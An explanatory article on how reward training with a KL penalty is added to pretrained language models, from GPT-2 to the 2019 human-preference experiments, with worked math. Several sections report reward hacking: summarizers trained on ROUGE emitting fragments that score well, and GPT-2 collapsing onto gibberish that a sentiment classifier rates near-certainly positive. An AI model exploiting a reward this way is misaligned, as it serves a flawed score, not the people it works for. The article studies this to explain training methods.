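# How reward is added to a language model trained only to predict text, from GPT-2 onward

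## What GPT-2 was trained to do and what prediction leaves out

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build most of today's language models in two stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of text. In the second, the network generates text, a person or a program gives that text a score, called the reward, and further training makes high-scoring text more likely. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, went through only the first stage. Later that year, OpenAI researchers took the finished model and trained it further with a reward, and this order has since become standard.

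### Next-token prediction

GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), reads and writes tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and single bytes for anything else. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next, and these probabilities sum to one. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

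The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens and the bar means "given". Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the texts in the collection come out as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes the negative logarithm of the product, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

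loss = −ln p(s₁) − ln p(s₂ | s₁) − … − ln p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a training text starts "The cat" and continues "sat on the", and the network gives those three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The continuation then has probability 0.04, and its loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.92 = 3.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a training step raises the probability of "sat" from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability of the continuation rises to 0.06 and the loss falls to 2.81. The extra 0.1 comes from other possible words, such as "slept" and "purred", however good a sentence they would have made.

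Training GPT-2 to predict text requires no human labeling, because the targets are the input text shifted by one token. This is how Hugging Face, which distributes the model, describes the smallest version in *GPT-2*.

### GPT-2's data and sizes

Radford and colleagues built a training set called WebText by scraping the pages behind about 45 million links posted on the forum site Reddit, using every outbound link that had at least 3 karma (roughly, three approving votes). They excluded links from after December 2017. After they removed duplicates, cleaned the text and dropped all Wikipedia pages, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 GB of text. They trained four networks on WebText. The paper lists their sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, but the smaller counts are slightly wrong, and the smallest network has 124 million. In the paper, GPT-2 refers only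 to the largest network, though people now use the name for all four. Each network takes in up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

This training contained no reward. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives the whole objective as "predict the next word". The karma filter comes closest to a reward, since a vote is a kind of judgment, and Radford and colleagues treat karma as a rough sign that users found a link interesting, educational or just funny. But the filter selected other people's pages before training began. It never scored GPT-2's writing, and their paper doesn't mention giving a page with 3,000 karma more weight than a page with 3.

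### What the loss cannot express

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose 100 web pages contain a question about the capital of Australia, followed by "Canberra" on 30 pages and "Sydney" on 70. A network that gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 and Sydney 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats on that word. One that gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 has an average loss of 1.64 nats. The second network would be far more useful to someone who wants the correct answer, but training would push its probabilities towards those of the first.

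GPT-2 made mistakes of this kind with some confidence. Radford and colleagues list its most confident answers to a set of factual questions. One is California, at 59.2%, for the largest US state by land mass. It is unclear whether WebText contains that error, and the association between "largest state" and California may have been enough to produce it. Either way, the loss has no term for truth. Hugging Face quotes OpenAI's warning that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

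Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes likelihood training as a kind of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. But WebText has millions of "experts", and the network has to copy the bad ones along with the good. Branwen, who had used GPT-2 to generate poetry and music, knew a partial remedy, which was to put the author's name in front of each training text and then prompt with the name of an author he liked. He doubted that putting "5 stars" in front of a text would work as well, because goodness is a subtler property than authorship or genre. OpenAI did fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that users could ask for a given star rating, but the rating controls the reviewer's opinion of the product, not how well the review is written.

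The loss also counts errors one token at a time. A perfect predictor would still get whole texts right, including their endings, because the sum over tokens equals the negative log-probability of the whole text. But the sum doesn't weigh errors by how much they matter. If the network gives the word "not" a probability of 0.1 in a sentence about a medicine, that word adds 2.3 nats to the loss, the same as a decorative adjective with that probability, even though getting "not" wrong could poison someone. A network of limited size reduces its loss as much by learning the adjective as by learning the "not". Branwen blames word-by-word training for the typical machine text of the time, which had flawless sentences unrelated to what came ten sentences earlier and, after a few pages, repeated "the the the".

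In pretraining, the network predicts each word from the words before it in the training text, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias. An odd word creates a context unlike the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors accumulate. Researchers had tried feeding the network its own words during training, but cross-entropy then has no sensible target. In the paper's example, the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk". The next word in the reference is still "walk", so the loss trains the network to produce it a second time. Text that the network composes itself therefore needs its own score, which a reference text cannot always supply.

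OpenAI reported that GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself, changed topic suddenly, or described fires burning under water. It also found that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in its training data. So GPT-2 could already write decent continuations, but its training did not distinguish them from poor ones.

### Policy, reward and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a number called the reward for the result, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applies these terms to sequence generation by treating everything generated so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Under these definitions, a pretrained language model is already a policy.

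A language model can be trained further without a reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of example answers. It changes which text the network imitates but keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the limits described above still apply.

One more quantity matters because a policy can collect reward while its text falls apart. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy q and a reference p it is

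KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × [ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

with the sum running over all possible outcomes x. If q and p agree, it is zero. If the reference gives two tokens 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It grows large when the policy favours text that is nearly impossible under the reference.

### Reward for generated text before GPT-2

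By 2019, researchers had been training text generators on reward for years, mostly with scores that a program could compute. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. Ordinary training cannot optimize these scores directly because they have no usable derivative, but RL can because it needs only their values.

Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, an RL algorithm from 1992. The network writes a sentence and receives its BLEU or ROUGE score at the end. Training then raises the probability of the chosen words if the score beat an estimated average and lowers it if the score fell short. From a random start, training never converged in a reasonable time, because with some 10,000 words to choose from at each of 10 to 30 positions, a random policy almost never produces a high-scoring sentence. So they pretrained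 the network with cross-entropy, then used REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence, then for a few more, until it covered the whole sentence. Compared with prediction alone, ROUGE-2 on headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22 and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

In the same experiments, training with ROUGE as the reward raised the ROUGE score on headlines but lowered the score on BLEU, a closely related measure. The network trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 in BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the network trained on prediction alone.

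Human readers confirmed the problem two years later. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, first by prediction and then with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers each rated the summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them:

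| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only, after prediction | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and prediction loss together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE score and the worst summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored higher than the readable versions from the other two networks. Training on the reward and the prediction loss together made the summaries readable and kept part of the ROUGE gain. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) used the same mixed training with a more carefully chosen metric as the reward and reports a better model.

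Jaques and colleagues found a more principled anchor. In the earlier methods RL simply overwrote the predictor it started from. *Sequence Tutor* keeps a frozen copy of the predictor as the reference p and trains the new policy q to maximize

E[reward] / c − KL(q‖p)

where E is the average over sequences that the policy generates and the constant c sets how much the reward counts. The policy gains from a high score and pays for each departure from what it learned by prediction. The KL term also discourages it from collapsing onto a few favourite outputs, since it contains a bonus for variety. With rules of music theory as the reward, this produced melodies that listeners rated as significantly more pleasing than the predictor's own. With rewards for drug-like molecules, a larger share of the generated strings described valid molecules.

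Conversation has few rules like those of music theory to base a reward on. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) therefore took its rewards from how people reacted in chat, such as the sentiment of a reply or the length of the conversation. The researchers had collected these chats with over 40 dialogue models, and they trained the new policy on this fixed collection, without any conversations of its own until training was over. A penalty on KL divergence again kept the policy near a pretrained model. In live conversations afterwards, the policy did significantly better than those trained with earlier methods for learning from a fixed collection.

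The remaining part, the reward model, came from research outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips from simple games and asked which looked more correct. As Branwen explains, RL on a large network needs millions of scores, and no one has the patience to give that many. But a second network, the reward model, can learn to predict people's choices from a few thousand comparisons and then supply the millions of scores. This made it possible to reward qualities that nobody can write as a formula.

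All of the text systems above started from narrow predictors. Ranzato and colleagues' headline writer had 128 hidden units and learned from 179,414 pairs of sentences and headlines, and they had to train another network from scratch for translation. GPT-2 was a strong general predictor that beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without further training. It would also attempt a summary if someone typed "TL;DR:" after an article. The summaries were poor, barely better by ROUGE than three sentences picked at random from the article. But removing the "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the network had learned something about summarizing from web text alone. Training with a reward could now start from a policy that already attempted many tasks in fluent English. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) took this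 approach, combining GPT-2 with Christiano's comparisons and Jaques's KL penalty.

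## Why a trained predictor can be given a reward

OpenAI's researchers could train GPT-2 on a reward without redesigning it, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of choices, and a language model generates text by making choices with known probabilities. Keeping the text sensible is harder. A model trained only on the reward drifts into nonsense, so the training needs a term that preserves what the model learned from prediction.

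### A predictor that generates text is a policy

Write x for a prompt and y for the text that follows it. GPT-2 assigns a probability ρ(x) to the prompt and ρ(xy) to the prompt and continuation together, so the probability that it continues x with y is

ρ(y | x) = ρ(xy) / ρ(x)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this a probabilistic policy, and its RL training starts from an exact copy of it.

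*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) treats the next token as the action, as *Sequence Tutor* did. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit, and the reward for the whole text comes then. One can also treat the whole text as a single action, because its probability is the product of its token probabilities. The formulas then need only the text's probability, p(y), with the prompt left implicit.

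A trained predictor can be given a reward because the mathematics requires only a distribution that a program can sample from and differentiate. The RL researcher Richard Sutton objects, however, that prediction is no basis for learning from reward.

### Two gradients side by side

Pretraining raises the average log-probability of texts from a collection D. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. For prediction it is

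∇ E[ln p(y)] = E[ Σₜ ∇ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ], with y from the collection D

Training on reward raises the average reward of the model's own texts, which is Σ p(y) r(y) over all possible texts. Only p depends on the parameters, so the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇p(y). By the chain rule ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇ ln p(y), which turns the sum back into an average over samples:

∇ E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) × Σₜ ∇ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ], with y from the model itself

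This second formula is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues used in 2015, is its simplest application. The sum over tokens is the same in both formulas. Reward training takes its text from the model instead of the collection, and multiplies each text's gradient by its reward instead of counting every text equally. If the reward is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for all others, the update amounts to next-token training on the acceptable samples. Pretraining and reward training can therefore use the same network, the same parameters and nearly the same program.

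Because the reward enters the formula only as a number, it can come from a person, a program or another network.

In practice the program subtracts a baseline b from each reward, as Ranzato and colleagues did with their estimated average. The difference is the advantage, in the notation of Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Without a baseline, an update with all-positive rewards would push up every sampled text, good or bad, and only the differences in size would matter. Subtracting b reduces this noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

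E[∇ ln p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 0.70. If the model has one adjustable score per continuation and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them, the gradient of the average reward with respect to each score is p × (r − 0.70), where p is the continuation's probability and r is its reward. The gradients are −0.35 for A, +0.12 for B and +0.23 for C, so the first step lowers A's probability and raises those of B and C. As C becomes more likely, the average reward rises above 1. B's reward is then below average, so its gradient becomes negative too.

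### Reward as the only goal

If this training continues, C ends up with all the probability. The average reward is a weighted average of 0, 1 and 3, so it reaches its maximum of 3 only if the model always writes C. Likewise, with any number of texts, if one scores highest, the policy with the highest expected reward always produces that text. If several texts tie for the top score, every way of dividing all the probability among them gives the same expected reward, including giving all of it to one.

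Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would still be the optimum with a perfect reward and a training run that tried every possible text, so it isn't caused by a bad reward or too little exploration. They concede that there is a case for wanting only the single best output in translation or summarization. But they argue that a full distribution also represents the model's uncertainty, which matters in high-stakes uses, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

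*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective itself, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. Suppose each step of an idealized training rule multiplies every text's probability by exp(η r), where r is the text's reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With η = 1, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two texts by e (about 2.7) every 100 steps. However small the advantage, the probability of the lower-reward text therefore approaches zero as training continues. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, which makes the probabilities proportional to reward. In the example above, they would be 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

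OpenAI's researchers saw the collapse in GPT-2 when they trained it to continue excerpts from books. The reward came from a classifier they had trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* prints six samples from a model trained without a penalty, two for each of three unrelated excerpts, and all six read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The model's mean score was about +8.0, which is equivalent to the classifier assigning a 99.97% probability of being positive. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. The strings then varied a little, but they were still gibberish and scored about the same.

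Collapse explains why the six samples are identical. The string is so bad because the classifier, which was trained on real reviews, gives unreliable scores to text that no reviewer would write. A better classifier would have favoured a better string, but the policy could still have collapsed onto it.

Ramamurthy and colleagues obtained a milder result with the smallest GPT-2. They trained it to continue partial film reviews as positively as possible, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), an RL algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. They measured naturalness by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

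| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| PPO with KL penalty, no discounting | 0.651 | 41.0 |

Without the penalty, the reward rose far more and fluency fell. Perplexity increased from 33.8 to 41.9, or about 0.21 nats per token, which is a clear loss but much milder than the repetition in "These These These". In their standard runs, Ramamurthy and colleagues also discounted the final reward by 5% for each token of distance, so that early tokens received less of it. When they removed this discount and kept the penalty, as the last row shows, perplexity rose almost as much. The penalty therefore protected fluency in this experiment only in combination with other settings.

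### A charge for leaving the base model

The usual remedy is the KL penalty from *Sequence Tutor*. Multiplied by c, which is now written β, its objective becomes

J(p) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(p‖p₀)

where p₀ is the frozen copy of the model and β is the price of one nat of divergence in units of reward. At β = 0.1, an extra nat is worth paying for only if it brings at least 0.1 more reward.

For a single text y, the penalized reward is r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p(y) is the probability the policy gives the text and p₀(y) is the probability the frozen copy gives it. Each of these is a product of token probabilities, so the penalty is a sum with one term per token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the text. If the policy gives a token a probability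 of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the penalty for choosing that token is β ln 3, or about 1.10β. The penalty is negative if the policy gives the token a lower probability than the frozen copy does. Averaged over the policy's own texts, the log-ratio for the whole text is the KL divergence, which is never below zero.

A short identity, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma, explains why the entropy bonus failed and the KL penalty works:

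−KL(p‖p₀) = H(p) + E[ln p₀(y)]

H(p), the entropy of the policy, is the term in the penalty that rewards variety. The other term is the average log-probability of the policy's texts under the base model, which heavily penalizes strings that the base model would almost never write. The runs with only the entropy bonus lacked this term.

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, the KL penalty also helped define the task. The researchers asked people to judge only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The penalty also kept the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid.

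All this assumes that the reference model is already fairly good at the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested two tasks where the pretrained model did badly, writing a sentence from a set of given concepts and describing a table in words. The KL penalty pushed the policy towards nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference reduced the problem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. It finds that output diversity keeps falling during training if there is no KL penalty. The penalty helps a capable base model keep some of its diversity but lowers its accuracy on the training tasks, while a weak base model may learn too little because the penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

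### The optimum in closed form

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and deriving it takes only a few lines. Written out as a sum over all texts, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) × [r(y) − β ln p(y) + β ln p₀(y)]

Since r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) × [ln p(y) − ln( p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) )]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the numbers p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

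p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(p) = β ln Z − β × KL(p‖p*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so p* is the only policy that maximizes J(p). It is the base model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by the exponential of that output's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

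For texts A, B and C with rewards 0, 1 and 3, setting β = 1 gives Z = 0.50 × 1 + 0.40 × 2.72 + 0.10 × 20.09, or about 3.60. Dividing each term by Z yields the third row of this table:

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL from base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.004 |
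| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 3.00 | 2.29 |

At β = 10 the reward barely changes the distribution. At β = 1 the best text, C, becomes the most common, but the model still produces the others. At β = 0.25 the model writes almost nothing but C, and its KL of 2.29 nats is close to the 2.30 (ln 10) of a model that writes only C.

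Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes Z and leaves a simple rule for their odds:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β )

In the base model, C is one fifth as likely as A. At β = 1, C's reward advantage of 3 multiplies that ratio by about 20, which makes C about four times as likely as A. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

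A text with base probability zero stays at zero, because p₀(y) multiplies the reward's contribution. The penalty also rules out such a text, since giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. A language model like GPT-2 gives no text a probability of exactly zero, because its output layer assigns every token some probability. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, notes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring texts that the base model can produce.

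Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse, mostly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the base model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. Yet the β = 0.25 row satisfies this theorem even though A's probability is only 0.00003. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the target distribution itself tends to concentrate under common settings, such as a low β or a reward that gives all correct answers the same score. By the odds rule, two equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had in the base model. If one correct solution was a hundred times as likely as another before training, it remains so at the optimum, whatever β is. Penalized training therefore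 preserves variety only as far as the base model had it and β allows it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target so that it explicitly covers several good outcomes.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for p* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give an updated, or posterior, probability. Korbak and colleagues interpret p* as a posterior, where the base model is the prior and the evidence is that the text is good, with likelihood exp(r(y)/β).

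A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting 3 from each reward in the example makes them −3, −2 and 0, with likelihoods of 0.050, 0.135 and 1 at β = 1. Multiplying these by the priors 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gives 0.025, 0.054 and 0.100, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56, as before.

This interpretation is most natural when the reward is a log-probability. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text y is inoffensive, then p* at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.25, the likelihood is raised to the fourth power, as if four independent judges had all judged the text inoffensive.

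This reading explains the KL penalty, which otherwise looks ad hoc, as the term that brings in the prior. Korbak and colleagues also use the reading to separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A model can write badly because its designers specified the wrong target or because training failed to get close to the right one, and these faults need different fixes.

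Korbak and colleagues also conclude that RL is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximization degenerates without a KL term. Generative Distributional Control, which fits the model to a target distribution by minimizing the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, performs about as well as penalized RL, although its objective isn't equivalent to RL. From these two observations, they infer that penalized RL succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward.

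The mathematics doesn't support that division of credit. The identity J(p) = β ln Z − β × KL(p‖p*) holds for every policy, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from p*. The target p* also depends on the reward. If every text has the same reward, p* equals p₀ and there is nothing to learn. The success of Generative Distributional Control does show that RL is not the only way to use a preference.

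RL can also include the penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats the penalized objective as a form of RL whose theory is a simple extension of the theory for RL with an entropy bonus. Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty for sequence models as an RL method in 2016. The policy at β = 0.25 is a valid Bayesian posterior and still puts 99.9% of its probability on one text, so the claim that minimizing a divergence naturally avoids collapse is too strong.

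Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, accept the Bayesian derivation but also raise a practical objection, that it supplies a loss and no way to minimize it. The reward model scores finished text, and no derivative passes through the sampling of tokens, so training on this loss directly still needs the policy gradient. Mukobi and colleagues consider policy-gradient methods complicated and unstable, so they use a supervised method instead, which requires changing the loss. Korbak (2024) takes a more moderate position than in his earlier work. *Aligning language models with human preferences* presents RL from human feedback as a special case of matching a target distribution, and shows that a technique from RL makes the gradient estimates of other matching methods less noisy.

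So Korbak and colleagues are right about the target, and their case against RL is really a case against leaving out the penalty.

### What a training run achieves

The derivation proves which policy is best, but it assumes that the policy can take any form and that the maximization is exact, and neither is true in practice. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments on style, the continuations were 24 tokens long. With 50,257 possible tokens at each position, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations, and Z is a sum over all of them. The main training runs used 2 million continuations.

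The OpenAI researchers measured how far this left them from the optimum. They estimated the reward of p* by drawing many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, PPO's policies had significantly lower reward than this estimate at the same KL divergence, though more training largely closed the gap. The researchers could not make the comparison at large divergences, because the continuations that p* favours rarely appeared in the base model's samples. They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. The exact optimum has a single KL value for each β, so at least some of these runs had not reached it.

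The gap can be very large for rare texts. If the example included a fourth text, D, with a base probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 10, the formula would give D about 94% of the probability at β = 0.25. But the policy gradient uses only texts that the model has sampled, and the base model would need about a trillion samples to produce D once. Whether training finds a text like D depends on whether rewards for more common texts also make D more likely.

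The optimum may also lie outside the distributions the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this for a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. Suppose the network can represent a varied policy that is 99% valid at a KL of 1 nat, and a policy that repeats a single valid output at a KL of 8 nats. Their penalized scores are 0.99 − β and 1 − 8β. At β = 0.01 the varied policy scores higher, 0.98 against 0.92. At β = 0.001 the repetitive one does, 0.992 against 0.989. A varied, fully valid policy would score higher than both, but training cannot reach it if the network cannot represent it. Under these conditions, a small β makes the model collapse to repetitive output even though the formula's optimum is varied.

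In experiments that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, the average reward during training grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues mention this regularity, but their account doesn't explain it. The closed form offers part of an explanation. If the rewards of the base model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimum for a given β gains σ²/β in average reward at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ × √(2 × KL). However, this relation connects the optima for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured successive points of a training run, and the derivation doesn't show that a run passes through those optima.

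Training can also fail outright. Mukobi and colleagues tested a range of training settings on models of about 7 billion parameters. The loss exploded in 37% of their runs with RL from human feedback, and the reward rose in only 15%. These figures come from one implementation and a deliberately wide range of settings, so a well-tuned system should do better.

Finally, the program may not optimize the objective as written. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all texts, so programs estimate it from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that it matters how they use the estimate. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio ln(p/p₀) for each sampled token. If the program subtracts it from the reward, the gradient is correct on average. If the program instead adds it to the loss and differentiates it, the expected gradient is E[∇ ln p], which is zero by the same identity that keeps baselines from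 biasing the gradient. The penalty then does not, on average, move the model towards the base model, whatever the value of β.

Shah and colleagues tested such variants by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward but sometimes unstable with it in the loss. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular RL algorithm for reasoning models, puts a different, less noisy estimate in the loss. The gradient of this estimate is also biased, so it doesn't optimize the stated objective. At each token it follows the gradient of KL(p₀‖p) instead of KL(p‖p₀). This still pulls the policy towards the base model, and training with it was stable. Overall, the variants with a correct gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training tasks.

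## The 2019 experiment: GPT-2 rewarded by human choices

OpenAI's researchers put these parts together in September 2019, seven months after the company announced GPT-2. They paid people to choose the best of several GPT-2 outputs, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained GPT-2 on that reward with a KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* covers four tasks. In two, the model continues a book excerpt, either in a positive, happy way or with vivid physical detail. In the other two, it summarizes Reddit posts or CNN and Daily Mail articles. The method worked well on the continuations, but on the summaries it produced what the labelers chose, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

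The main results come from the second-largest GPT-2, which has 774 million parameters (the GPT-2 paper lists it at 762 million). For the continuations, the researchers first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference. They also lowered the temperature, a number T that divides the network's token scores before they become probabilities. A token that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.7 times as likely at T = 0.7, the setting for continuations and Reddit summaries, and four times as likely at T = 0.5, the setting for news. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which rebuilds the experiment from OpenAI's published code, reports that in an informal test without this scaling, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

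### Choosing the best of four

For each prompt, GPT-2 wrote four outputs, and a labeler working through the company Scale AI picked the best one. Because the labeler had to spend time reading each prompt, comparing four outputs instead of two made better use of that time.

In an earlier version, the researchers asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and the ratings drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the model's changing output. Ratings also made careless labelers hard to spot, because someone who always answers 7 looks competent if most scores are 7 or 8.

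The labelers had short instructions and about 100 examples judged by the researchers. For positive continuations, labelers were told to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative even if it was cheerful. For descriptive continuations, only physical details counted. A summary was good if it was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and bad if it included information not in the source or, for news articles, quotations that did not appear there word for word.

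### From choices to a reward

The reward model starts as a copy of GPT-2. The researchers replaced its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a randomly initialized layer that produces a single number at each token. The model reads the prompt and the output together. Hugging Face found that the code keeps only the number at the last token, when the model has read both.

Let x be the prompt, y₀ to y₃ the four outputs, b the labeler's choice and r the reward model's score. The loss for one comparison is

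loss = −ln [ exp(r(x, y_b)) / ( exp(r(x, y₀)) + exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃)) ) ]

(The paper prints this without the minus sign.) The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's choice. Suppose the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The model gives the first output a 53% chance of being chosen and the last a 7% chance. The loss is 0.63 if the labeler picks the first and 2.63 if the labeler picks the last. A model that scores all four equally has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. This is the same cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, but over four outputs instead of 50,257 tokens.

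Adding the same number to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine the average score. The scale of the scores also matters, because β sets how much reward is subtracted as the model diverges from the original GPT-2. The researchers therefore rescaled the reward model so that the original GPT-2's outputs had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, if the raw scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, the program multiplies each by 0.25 and subtracts 0.5. A rescaled score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average for the original GPT-2's outputs.

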